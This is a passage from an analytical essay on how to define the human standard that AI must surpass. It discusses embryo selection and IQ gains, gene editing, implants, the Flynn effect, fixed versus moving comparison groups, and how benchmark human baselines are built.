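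Assuming ten embryos is also optimistic. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the usual yield of an IVF cycle at three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. About 35 percent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 percent when she is 40. An embryo with an excellent score may also fail to implant. With five embryos and an $r^2$ of 0.10, the best has an expected gain of 3.9 points and the second best only 1.7, so losing the best removes more than half of the expected gain. When Gwern modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients, the expected gain from one score fell from about 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other.

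Karavani and colleagues tested the formula on the genomes of 919 young Greek men. They paired the genomes at random and simulated the embryos that 500 such pairs would produce. Their score predicted 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. The best of ten simulated embryos was about 3 points above the average, and the best of five about 2.5 points.

These are averages, and individual children's results would vary by far more than the average gain. In one example, a better score and ten embryos raise the expected IQ from 100 to 106, but the child still has a 95 percent chance of an IQ between 88 and 125 and about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

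They also looked at 28 large families with about ten adult children each to see what would have happened if the parents had used genetic scores to select for height. These scores explain about 24 percent of the variation in height, much more than they do for IQ. Even so, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five families that child was shorter than the siblings' average.

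Parents may also want to select for traits other than intelligence. If they select for four unrelated traits and weight them equally, they gain half as much in each as they would by selecting for that trait alone. Genetic variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, but a lower risk of most other psychiatric disorders.

### What companies claim

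At least three American companies have offered to predict the intelligence of embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, puts the gain from Heliospect's service at around 3 to 7 IQ points. Herasight screens for IQ along with height, longevity and health risks (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Nucleus Genomics made the largest claim, announcing in September 2026 that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

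The 14 points are the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't test would get a random embryo, not the worst one, so the expected gain from testing is half as large. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's white paper gives a gain of about 7 points for ten embryos and about 5 for five. Beck discusses a Metaculus forecasting question about whether genetic techniques that can raise IQ by 10 points will be on sale by 2050. A 7-point gain over the average embryo would fall about 3 points short of that threshold, although the 14 points Nucleus claims would exceed it.

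The white paper's arithmetic is correct. Nucleus says that its score accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings, and putting 0.19 into the formula as $r^2$ gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five. These results depend on whether the 19 percent is right. That figure is adjusted for the unreliability of the test that the score predicts, which measures verbal and numerical reasoning in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Nucleus checked the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, which is the right kind of check, but scores often lose much of their accuracy in people of other ancestries.

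The size of the improvement is another reason for caution. Karavani and colleagues projected in 2019 that a gain of 7 points from ten embryos would require a genetic study of about ten million people. According to the white paper, Nucleus trained its intelligence score on data from about 500,000 people. Better statistics could explain part of the improvement. Karavani and colleagues expected that combining data on IQ and education might double the share of variation predicted, but doubling their 4.3 percent gives 8.6 percent, well short of 19 percent. An independent team would have to repeat the test before anyone relied on the higher figure.

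Outside assessments are mostly sceptical. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos would add at most about 6 points, and compares this with the roughly 8 points by which a person's score differs, on average, between two sittings of a test. This comparison is fair for parents, who could never notice the gain in one child, but it matters less for a whole population, where test errors average out.

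In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides may be partly right, because a score can raise the average by several points and still usually miss the best embryo, as happened with height in the 28 families. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that such screening was unproven and that doctors shouldn't use it yet. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, also advises against routine use, partly because researchers haven't fully tested the scores in embryos.

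Nobody can yet check the predictions against adults born after this kind of screening. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the number of children born after it in the hundreds by 2025, with the oldest a little over five, and the price of a full cycle at 50,000 to 200,000 dollars. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that one patient paid about 10,000 dollars for Nucleus's screening.

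### Many rounds of selection in a laboratory

Animal breeders produce large changes by selecting over many generations. This would be too slow in humans, because ten generations would take about 250 years. In 2009 Carl Shulman described a four-step method for avoiding this delay. It is now called iterated embryo selection, and he and Bostrom developed it in their 2014 paper.

1. Test a set of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
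2. Take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to the desired amount, then implant the final embryos.

If each round added the 11.5 points of an ideal best-of-ten selection, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. With a score that predicts only 10 percent of the variation, they would add about 52 points. Real totals would be lower in both cases, because selection gradually uses up the genetic differences it works on. The score would also become less accurate, because many of the variants it counts have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited along with one that does, and each round of mixing separates some of these pairs.

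Ordinary embryo selection has already produced children, but nobody has reported the birth of a child from an egg or sperm grown from stem cells. Growing these cells is the main technical obstacle to iterated embryo selection. Most progress has been in mice and rats, with some in human cells. Conception, a company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is at an early stage of trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. The reference article *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median Metaculus forecast of 2033 for the first child born from a stem-cell-derived egg or sperm. Even then, scientists would have to repeat the cycle several times without accumulating damage, and one healthy birth wouldn't show that they could.

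Eggs made from stem cells would be useful even with a single round of selection, since a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos instead of five. In the table above, choosing from a hundred embryos with an $r^2$ of 0.10 gives a gain of 8.4 IQ points. But the laboratory has to test every embryo, and Gwern expects the cost to outweigh the benefit somewhere in the hundreds of embryos.

Repeated selection also causes inbreeding if it crosses only a few related embryos, so a laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful variants. With many donors, the final child would be only distantly related to the people raising it. Between 13 and 28 percent of the public approve of selecting for intelligence, depending on the survey. Shulman and Bostrom reply that approval of IVF was comparably low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and rose dramatically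 afterwards.

### Editing genes at many sites

Instead of selecting among embryos, a scientist could change an embryo's DNA directly. *Embryo Editing* lists the advantages of editing over selection. A clinic needs to edit only the embryo it is about to implant. If that embryo fails, the next one can receive the same edits, whereas in selection the next embryo has a lower score. The gains from editing also don't shrink as they do in selection, where each further improvement requires finding a rarer embryo.

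In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, targeting a single gene in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Intelligence, by contrast, depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A noticeable gain would need a great many edits in one embryo, and no one has shown that this can be done safely in an embryo that becomes a child.

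Scientists would also have to know which variants to change. Selection can use any variant that tends to accompany higher scores, but editing works only on variants that cause them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a laboratory makes 100 edits and that each edit to a causal variant adds 0.2 points. The child gains 10 points if half of the edits hit causal variants, and 4 points if only one in five does. If each edit also has a 1 percent chance of doing serious damage, only $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent, of embryos escape unharmed, so an error rate that is tolerable for one edit may be far too high for a hundred.

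Gwern also discussed building an entire genome from scratch, which would remove the limit on the number of changes. He thought this would cost up to a billion dollars and was probably decades away.

### Brain implants

A brain implant could help adults, so there would be no need to wait for a child to grow up. In his 2014 book, Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence (*SRG 4*, a reading-group summary). The surgery carries serious health risks. Healthy people already take in information through their eyes and ears at a rate that would be hard for an implant to beat, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. Someone whose implant delivered a textbook within a second wouldn't understand it any faster. Nor could people simply copy knowledge between brains, since each brain represents concepts in its own way.

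Brain implants in people have treated illness and restored abilities that healthy people already have. They relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and let some paralysed patients communicate or control a robot arm. To affect the human threshold, an implant would have to make healthy people measurably better at reasoning, learning or remembering. There is no good evidence yet that any implant has done this.

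A separate computer is a more practical way than an implant to get perfect arithmetic and a large memory. If a comparison allows people to use computers, the humans being compared already have some of the abilities that enthusiasts hope to get from implants.

### Could biology produce a superintelligence?

Bostrom was more optimistic about genetics. In the same book he argued that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, which would be a weaker form of superintelligence. He thought enough small improvements in existing methods would probably achieve this. He expected machines to become much more intelligent still, partly because people can copy and edit software.

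About 100 billion people have ever lived. If all their abilities had followed today's bell curve, the highest IQ among them would have been a little over 200, so the average would have to rise by about 100 points to match it. Ordinary embryo selection can't produce a gain close to that size. In theory, nine rounds of ideal iterated selection would be enough, provided that the gain per round didn't shrink.

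Nautilus' *Super intelligent humans are coming* suggests far larger gains, to IQs above 1,000, and points out that breeders have moved some plant and animal populations by as much as 30 SDs. But 30 SDs on the IQ scale is 450 points, which would give a score of only 550. The article questions whether IQ scores mean anything in this range but states confidently that such people would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Broiler chickens are more than four times as large as in 1957, but Karavani and colleagues use them as a warning, because selecting for growth gave the birds serious health problems. A brain that develops from an unprecedented combination of variants might also have problems, and no one could find out without raising the child.

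A different objection is that there is a limit to how much one person can learn. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant adapted Good's definition to describe an "ultraintelligent person", who could then produce even better people. Another replied that even someone 3 standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. That seems right, so such a person might master any one subject better than anyone before and still not meet a definition that covers practically every field.

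An intelligence explosion through human enhancement would also be slow. If each enhanced generation has to grow up and finish training before designing the next, one cycle takes at least 25 years, and five take at least 125.

### How enhancement would raise the thresholds

The effect on a threshold depends heavily on whether the threshold is an average or a maximum. The table below assumes that IQ follows a bell curve all the way to the extremes and that a random one percent of the world's 8 billion people all gain the same number of points. The first row uses the 2.5-point gain from Karavani and colleagues, and the second uses roughly the gain that Nucleus claims. No existing method offers the gains in the other two rows.

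| Gain for one percent of people | Average IQ | 99th percentile | Number of people above 160 | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | +0.03 | +0.03 | about 1 percent more | +0.05 |
| 7 points | +0.07 | +0.1 | about 5 percent more | +0.4 |
| 15 points | +0.15 | +0.5 | about 40 percent more | +4 |
| 30 points | +0.30 | +2 | about 8 times as many | +19 |

If one percent of people receive the gain, the average IQ rises by one percent of it. The number of people above 160 rises much faster, because the bell curve falls steeply there. A gain of 15 points puts one enhanced person in 740 above 160 instead of one in 31,600, about 43 times as many. A gain of 30 points puts one in 44 above 160, and the total would grow from about 250,000 people to about 2 million, most of them enhanced.

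The expected highest score rises from about 196 to about 200 in the third row and 215 in the fourth. If enhanced people count as part of the human standard, the best person would be noticeably harder for a machine to beat in those two rows, while the average person would be practically as hard to beat in every row.

The last two columns assume that ability follows a bell curve. If real ability falls off faster or more slowly at the extremes, those columns change a lot, while the average column stays the same. Early customers also aren't a random sample. If richer and better-educated parents buy most of the tests, and their children would score above average anyway, the same gain adds more people at the top.

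One percent of 8 billion is 80 million people, but only hundreds have been born from selected embryos so far. If one percent of all newborns came from selected embryos from now on, about 1.3 million would be born each year, and reaching 80 million would take about 60 years. The rows for modest gains therefore apply to roughly the 2080s, even if demand rises enormously.

A very large gain could raise the maximum IQ even if far fewer people received it. Suppose iterated selection produces just 100 children with an average IQ of 200 and the usual spread. The highest scorer among them would be expected to reach about 238, more than 40 points above today's expected maximum, while the average for humanity would rise by about a millionth of a point. Gwern thinks cloning outstanding donors could give immediate gains of 3 or 4 SDs, but cloning can't add anything to a donor's genes, so it would mostly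 produce more people near the top of the existing range. As far as anyone knows, no human has been cloned.

### Comparing the dates

A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen in late 2026 turns 18 in 2045 and might finish a doctorate around 2055 if they go into research. The few hundred children born earlier start to turn 18 in 2038, but they are too few, and their gains too small, to affect any threshold.

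The larger gains would come later still. Suppose the first birth from a stem-cell egg happens in 2033, as Metaculus forecasts, and scientists need another ten years to make repeated rounds safe. If they then spend five years on ten rounds, the first children would be born around 2049 and reach adulthood around 2067. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* lists several routes as plausibly feasible within two decades, including iterated selection and editing at many sites. Even on that schedule, the first children would not be adults until the 2060s.

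When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, AI experts tended to expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, so biology looked like a serious competitor. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that iterated selection might make people intelligent enough to change the odds of developing AI safely this century. It left open whether the odds would improve, since smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Both arguments hold only if AI develops slowly. Straight-line extrapolations from language models now reach top human performance on technical tasks in 2027 or 2028. Even if those dates are 15 years too early, AI would get there before a child selected as an embryo today finishes school.

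Biotechnology can be ignored in forecasts that end before about 2045, whichever comparison group is used, unless somebody develops an implant or another treatment that works in adults. Between 2045 and the 2060s, selected children will be joining the adult population, but with gains of 2 to 7 points they would raise even the highest score by less than half a point. Biotechnology therefore matters in practice only for later forecasts, mainly those that compare AI with the best individual or the best in each field. One example is a question about whether AI will surpass "the smartest human" by 2100. Another could be a law passed in 2027 that uses that phrase and has no expiry date, since a court may still be applying it when people born through iterated selection are adults.

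## Deciding whether the human side may change

A court in 2070 that has to decide whether a machine is smarter than "the smartest human" might have to compare it with someone who owes her abilities to iterated selection. Chalmers noted a similar problem when he listed ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence without building an AI first. People might improve their brains through genetics, drugs, surgery, implants or even education. But they would still count as human, at least in the near term, so in one sense even someone smarter than everybody before her would not have greater-than-human intelligence.

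He dealt with this through two stipulations. The baseline for human intelligence stays at current human standards, so later improvements in people don't raise it. And anyone whose thinking depends partly on non-biological components counts as an artificial system, whether those components are chips in the brain or outside devices that work as extensions of the mind. A person whose implant made her more intelligent than the most intelligent human of 2010, when the paper came out, would therefore count as AI+.

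The stipulations don't fully settle the case of the woman in court. She is wholly biological by Chalmers's rough test of whether a system has an organic, DNA-based composition. If she outthinks everyone who was alive in 2010, she is above the human baseline, but she isn't clearly AI+ because nothing in the stipulations makes her artificial. This does little harm to his argument, since he expected brains with a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, but a court would still have to classify her.

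### Fixed, moving and unenhanced comparison groups

One way to settle such cases is to use a fixed comparison group of people as they were at a stated date, with the abilities and tools they had then. Another is to use a moving comparison group of whoever is alive when someone makes the judgement, including enhanced people. A compromise is to include people from any date, but only if they are unenhanced.

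In this hypothetical example, a machine solves 850 of the 1,000 problems on a mathematics test and never improves. The table gives invented scores for the best human under each rule.

| Year | Fixed: best person of 2030 | Unenhanced: best unenhanced person alive | Moving: best person alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2070 | 800 | 840 | 900 |
| 2100 | 800 | 860 | 950 |

In 2030 the machine is better than the best human under every rule, and it doesn't change after that. By 2070 it is below the moving threshold, because some enhanced people now solve more problems than it does. By 2100 it is also below the best unenhanced person, who has had better teaching than anyone had in 2030.

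If the human group is fixed, a verdict stays true once somebody has reached it, which is what most forecasters want. But the verdict gradually stops mattering. In 2100 the machine would still be "superhuman" by the standard of 2030, even though the best living mathematician would beat it by 100 problems. A government that used the verdict to judge whether people could still check the machine's work would get the wrong answer. And if someone invents a new kind of task in 2060, there will be no scores for it from 2030.

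Whether something counts as superintelligent can also depend on the date chosen for the human level. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers discusses the economist Robin Hanson's observation that human societies have become vastly more capable over the last 100,000 years, perhaps by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. By the standard of people who lived 100,000 years ago, today's civilisation would already be far beyond the human level.

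A moving group is better for finding out whether people can currently keep up with machines, but it means that a machine that has surpassed humans can later lose that status. If a safety law covered only machines above a moving threshold, the machine in the table would be subject to inspection in 2030 and exempt in 2070, without having become any less dangerous. Forecasters would also have to predict how fast both machines and people improve.

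The compromise avoids most of this, but someone has to define "unenhanced". *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, judges chat by text with a computer and several people, and try to tell which is which. The rules define a "human" as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, either external (such as a computer) or internal (such as a neural implant). Genetic engineering also must not have raised the person above the level of 2001.

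The definition applies to the judges as well as to the people the computer has to resemble. This matters because a judge who uses an AI program to analyse the chats might catch a computer that would fool an unaided judge. Read literally, the rules exclude nearly everyone, since almost every adult in 2029 will have used a computer to help them think. The ban presumably covers only help during the test, but the organisers still have to decide whether a judge may use a spelling checker.

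The rules also allow people's knowledge to change. Judges in 2029 will have had years of practice with chatbots and will think of questions that nobody would have asked in 2001. A program that could have fooled the judges of 2001 might therefore lose Kurzweil the bet.

A more general definition of enhancement doesn't remove the difficulty. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) defines enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond what counts as normal, or gives them abilities that normal people lack. On this definition a COVID-19 vaccine is partly an enhancement, because immunity to the virus isn't part of the normal human condition. Restricting the rule to enhancements of thinking easily solves that problem, but the word "normal" creates a harder one. If most parents in 2070 use embryo selection, a selected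 child will be normal, and a rule meant to exclude her from the comparison will include her.

### Rising test scores and re-normed tests

The human side of the comparison had already changed before anyone selected embryos. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, according to two large reviews cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who first documented it systematically in the 1980s.

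IQ scores don't show the rise, because the average is 100 by definition. When a test gets old, its publisher re-norms it by giving a new version to a new sample of people and setting their average at 100 again. Flynn's *Beyond the Flynn Effect* compares American children who took successive versions of a Wechsler test. The first column of scores below uses his figures, and the second subtracts 17.6 points from each.

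| Children tested in | Average IQ by the standard of 1947–48 | Average IQ by the standard of 2002 | Average IQ by their own generation's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | 100 | 82.4 | 100 |
| 1972 | 107.6 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 1989 | 113.0 | 95.4 | 100 |
| 2002 | 117.6 | 100 | 100 |

The last column alone shows no change over 54 years. But if the whole bell curve moved up by 17.6 points, a machine that did exactly as well as a child at the 99th percentile in 1947–48 would have outscored only 87 or 88 percent of children in 2002. It would have passed a threshold at the 90th percentile of living children in 1947–48 and failed it in 2002.

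Re-norming can change decisions about people in the same way. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reports on a study of 8,944 special education assessments in nine American school districts. Children with IQs near 70, the rough cutoff for intellectual disability, lost almost 6 points on average when they took a re-normed test. Among children who took the old version and then the new one, the share who scored just below 70 and got a recommendation for special education tripled, with no such jump among children who took the same version twice. One of the psychologists involved pointed out that two equally able children in the same classroom could get different diagnoses because they took different versions.

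The version of an IQ test can determine whether an American prisoner on death row is executed, because in 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Professional guidelines therefore call for psychologists to subtract 0.3 points from a score for every year since the publisher collected the test's norms. But that correction may now be too large. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared the scores of 186 people who had taken both the old and the new version of the main Wechsler test for adults, half of them taking the old one first. The difference implied a rise of only 1.2 points per decade. A second comparison, with 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same figure.

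If a prisoner scores 72 on a test with norms 16 years old, the standard correction of 4.8 points lowers his score to 67. At 1.2 points per decade, the correction is only 1.9 points, and his score stays just above 70. Winter and colleagues caution that their samples were small and that the pandemic came between the two versions of the test. Anyone who corrects an AI threshold for changes in the population will face the same uncertainty about the rate.

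Correcting by the average change may also be wrong at the extremes. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 adolescents in which scores rose by 3.5 points per decade among those with IQs above 130 but fell by 4.9 points among those below 70. In that population, a threshold near the top would have risen while one near the bottom fell.

Elsewhere, the average score has fallen. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* mentions declines in 13 countries, and *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports recent stagnation or decline in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. If the threshold moves with human scores, a machine that narrowly missed the median could pass a few years later without improving, because human scores had fallen.

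#### Whether the gains are gains in intelligence

Flynn thought it absurd to take the scores at face value. By today's standards, the average American of 1900 would have had an IQ between 50 and 70, so most people would have had an intellectual disability. About a fifth of Flynn's own generation would also have been at or below 70. He said anyone old enough to remember that generation knows this is false.

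Flynn based his explanation on how unevenly scores had risen across the parts of the test. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained 24 points on Similarities, which has questions such as what dawn and dusk have in common, but only 4 points on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. He thought that science had taught people to apply logic to abstract categories, whereas earlier generations had mostly applied it to concrete, everyday matters. In his view, they scored lower on Similarities because they had little practice at such questions, not because they were stupid.

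This seems to conflict with the general factor, since someone who is good at one part of the test tends to be good at the others. Flynn resolves the conflict with an analogy from the decathlon, where good sprinters also tend to be good high jumpers. If a country becomes obsessed with the 100 metres, its sprint times may improve enormously over thirty years while its high jumps stay the same. Even then, good sprinters will still tend to be good high jumpers. The correlation between two abilities at one time doesn't determine whether they will improve together over time.

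Later studies fit this fairly well. *To g or Not to g?* studied 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999 and found that gains on each part of the test were not strictly proportional to how closely that part reflects the general factor. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened.

A machine can lose much of its lead over people on one task and keep it on another. A machine that outscored 99 percent of children in 1947–48 on both Similarities and arithmetic would, with the same scores, have outscored about 77 percent of children in 2002 on Similarities but still more than 98 percent on arithmetic. A correction based on overall IQ would be wrong for both. For a threshold that covers many tasks, keeping the original group's results on each task is safer than adjusting one overall score.

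Hanson had argued that the prediction of superintelligence within centuries was too weak to be interesting, because the Flynn effect and cultural progress would eventually produce it anyway. Chalmers replied that a gain of three points per decade, if it continued, would add up to only 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best and far short of AI++. On today's scale, a gain of 90 points would put the average person at 190, just below the score of about 196 expected for the highest scorer alive now. At the rate that Winter and colleagues found, the gain over 300 years would be 36 points.

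### Tools, and building a superintelligence first

Tools change faster than brains, and relying on them can make people worse at working without them. Norwegian conscripts' test scores rose until the mid-1990s, after which their arithmetic and vocabulary declined sharply. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, one group of researchers attributed the decline partly to people's use of digital tools for calculation and partly to outdated vocabulary questions. If they are right about the tools, conscripts today can do less arithmetic unaided than their fathers could at the same age, but more with a phone. Whether the human side of the comparison has risen or fallen then depends on whether people are allowed to use their phones.

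If people may use any tool they like, a machine might never surpass them, because they can use the machine. Suppose a person working alone gets a result worth $H$ on some task, and the machine gets $X$. If the person may consult the machine and can tell which of the two results is better, their combined result is

$$\max(H, X) \ge X$$

so the machine can at best tie. In practice people sometimes overrule a correct answer and end up with a worse one, but it would be strange to call a machine superintelligent only because its users kept spoiling its work. OpenAI's definition, under which the smartest humans have AI to help them, therefore makes sense only if that help comes from weaker systems than the one under test.

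Genewein and colleagues note that people with better technology, education and textbooks can do more, so any threshold that depends on human performance changes as these improve. In the extreme case, humans could in principle match a superintelligence on every task by first inventing one and then having it do the task. If that counted as a human achievement, no machine could ever qualify as superhuman.

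Genewein and colleagues address this by restricting what the humans have. A superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts while working at least ten times as fast. The experts get ten years and only the technology and cultural products of 2010, which include search engines, ordinary software and everything people had written by then, but no modern AI. Genewein and colleagues say that such a group could not build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

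History gives them some support. Real AI researchers started from the technology of 2010, and ten years later their best-known language model was GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but often made elementary mistakes. But the field was not well coordinated, and it got much further in the next six years. With twenty years instead of ten, the experts might come much closer to building the machine they are competing with, so the time limit matters as much as the starting date.

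Suppose that in 2035 a system designs a drug in eight months. Experts from 2010 would have needed ten years, but experts in 2035 need only six months with their own AI tools. The system is 15 times faster than the 2010 group, which is enough to meet the threshold on that task, yet it is slower than the experts of its own time. A fixed comparison group usually has this drawback, and Genewein and colleagues accept it because they want superintelligence to mean a clear step above today's individuals.

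Their rule also favors the system, because the experts know only the science of 2010 and the system has presumably read everything since. A system that designs a treatment around the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which researchers introduced in 2012, starts with a discovery that its human competitors would have to make for themselves. Part of its lead would come from the work of later scientists rather than its own ability. A fairer test would also keep the later discoveries from the system, but developers would have to train a separate version without them.

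Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative test, under which humans must add virtually nothing to the system's performance. This test does not require choosing a reference year for the human experts. Suppose the experts of 2010 would solve 40 of 100 research problems. A system that solves 80 alone and 88 with human help is well ahead of those experts, but it fails the alternative test because humans still contribute eight solutions. A later system that solves 95 with or without human help passes.

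Genewein and colleagues set the alternative aside because people might go on contributing in this way for a long time, and because it wrongly suggests that humans would be obsolete. It also wouldn't fully solve the problem of humans changing, because the people who help the system would be those alive at the time of the test. If they are enhanced, they may add something that ordinary people could not.

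### Borderline cases between human and machine

A rule about tools has to distinguish using a tool from changing the person. Erler and Müller describe the usual distinction, in which an enhancement alters how someone's mind works, whereas a calculator does the multiplication for its user. They use "intellectual augmentation" to cover both. The term includes a device that stimulates the brain to improve concentration, and also one that reads brain activity and only alerts the wearer when their attention wanders. The second device is connected to the brain, but it acts more like a colleague's reminder than an enhancement.

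Some philosophers reject the line altogether. According to the extended mind thesis, which Chalmers proposed with Andy Clark in 1998, a device that someone constantly relies on can be part of their mind. Someone who never makes a decision without an AI assistant would then be a partly non-biological thinker and therefore, by Chalmers's stipulation, an artificial system. On the usual view, the same person is an ordinary human with a very good tool.

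An emulated brain, a computer simulation detailed enough to behave like the original, is harder to classify. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two routes to a non-biological mind. Engineers might replace a brain's parts gradually, or scan the brain and load the result into a computer. If they replace one percent of someone's neurons each month, the process takes a little over eight years. The person becomes artificial in the first month under the stipulation about non-biological parts, and in the 51st month under a rule that goes by the majority of neurons. Some would say the person remains human throughout.

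The emulation wouldn't necessarily be more intelligent than the original, even if it ran a thousand times as fast and could do 19 years of thinking in a week, because Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate. Emulations could also distort a comparison group that changes with the living population. There are about 6 billion adults, so if somebody ran 7 billion copies of one brilliant person and each copy counted as a living human, the median human would be as intelligent as that person.

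The table covers five cases in 2070, each considered separately. Each outperforms everyone else alive, and everyone from 2026 using 2026 tools, on virtually every task. The first three verdict columns show whether the case is greater than human under each of the three rules. The last column shows whether it is greater than biological, which a biological case can't be.

| Case | Fixed group (2026) | Moving group | Unenhanced humans | Greater than biological? |
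|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo-selected adult | yes | no, she belongs to the group | depends on whether selection counts as enhancement | no |
| Person with a brain implant | yes | no, he belongs to the group | yes, if the implant improves his thinking | yes, if one non-biological part is enough |
| Person using an AI assistant | yes | no, if tools are allowed | yes, because of the assistant | yes, if the assistant counts as part of the mind |
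| Emulated brain | yes | depends on whether it counts as a living person | yes | yes |
| Cultured human neurons | yes | yes | yes | no |

The three rules each give a different answer about the embryo-selected adult. Under the unenhanced rule, she arguably counts as unenhanced, because nobody altered her genes and her parents might have had the same child by chance. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor excludes only people whom genetic engineering has raised above the human level of 2001, so someone who was only selected as an embryo would probably qualify as human.

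The difference between "greater than human" and "greater than biological" is clearest in the last two rows. A network of human neurons in a laboratory dish isn't a person, so if it outthought everybody, it would be greater than human under all three rules. It could never be greater than biological, though, because it consists of living cells. An emulated brain contains no living cells, so it can be greater than biological. But if the law recognises it as a person, it may raise the human standard instead of surpassing it.

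"Greater than biological" also needs a date. *The Biointelligence Explosion* imagines people who re-engineer their skulls to fit larger brains and then keep enlarging their minds. If the phrase covers every biological mind that could ever exist, nobody can say when a machine has passed the best one. If it covers only those alive in 2026, the best is almost certainly a human, and the threshold is "the smartest human of 2026". The essay's future people also have chips in their brains, so they would count as artificial by Chalmers's stipulation.

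The rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor define a computer as non-biological, and allow emulations of neurons but not neurons themselves. If a dish of cultured neurons fooled the judges in 2029, Kurzweil would still lose, although Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly allows a superintelligence to be made of cultured brain tissue.

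## Measuring people and machines against the threshold

Someone who sets a threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in 2026 still has to find out how well those adults perform. Researchers do this by giving people the same test as the AI system and comparing the system's score with theirs, which is called a human baseline. They have to decide whom to recruit, what to pay them, how long to give them, which tools to allow and how to combine their scores. Testing the system involves similar choices, which can change whether it meets the threshold just as much.

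### How researchers make a human baseline

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, has a fairly careful human baseline. Its developers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and checked their résumés. Each biologist had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one finished. The developers banned AI help and enforced the ban by taking screenshots and comparing the biologists' answers with those of AI models. The baseline is the biologists' average score.

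Other teams have made very different choices and let their human participants use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI system can build other AI agents for business tasks, and lets its human participants use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design AI experiments. An AI program wrote the code for both the models and the human experts, but the experts had to think of the experiments and interpret the results without AI help.

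| Baseline | People | Time per task | AI help | Human score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ABC-Bench* | biologists with a doctorate or equivalent | up to 5 hours | none | average |
| *AppSci-Bench* | two per task | about 4 hours | coding assistant | each attempt separately |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 AI researchers, at least two per task | up to 120 hours | coding only | best attempt on each task |

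The AppSci-Bench agent scored below the stronger of the two humans on most tasks, but both humans could use Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. The comparison therefore measures what a person can add to the model, and a person working without it might well have scored below the agent.

The last column matters as much as the others. The better of two randomly chosen experts outperforms two thirds of all experts on average, and the best of three outperforms three quarters. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 experts for eight tasks, or three per task if each did one. With three per task, a system that matches their "expert baseline" is at roughly the 75th percentile of such experts, well above the typical expert but well below the best in the field.

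### What reviews of human baselines have found

Many baselines are worse than these. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and scores with no estimate of uncertainty. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) criticizes the surprising number of tests that are presented as measures of human-like performance but use no human data.

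A small sample of experts makes the threshold imprecise. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of protein design, recruited 11 researchers. Suppose experts' scores on such a test have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 11 experts then has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points at 95 percent confidence, so a system that scores 10 points above their average may be no better than the average expert. With 100 experts, the margin would be 4 points.

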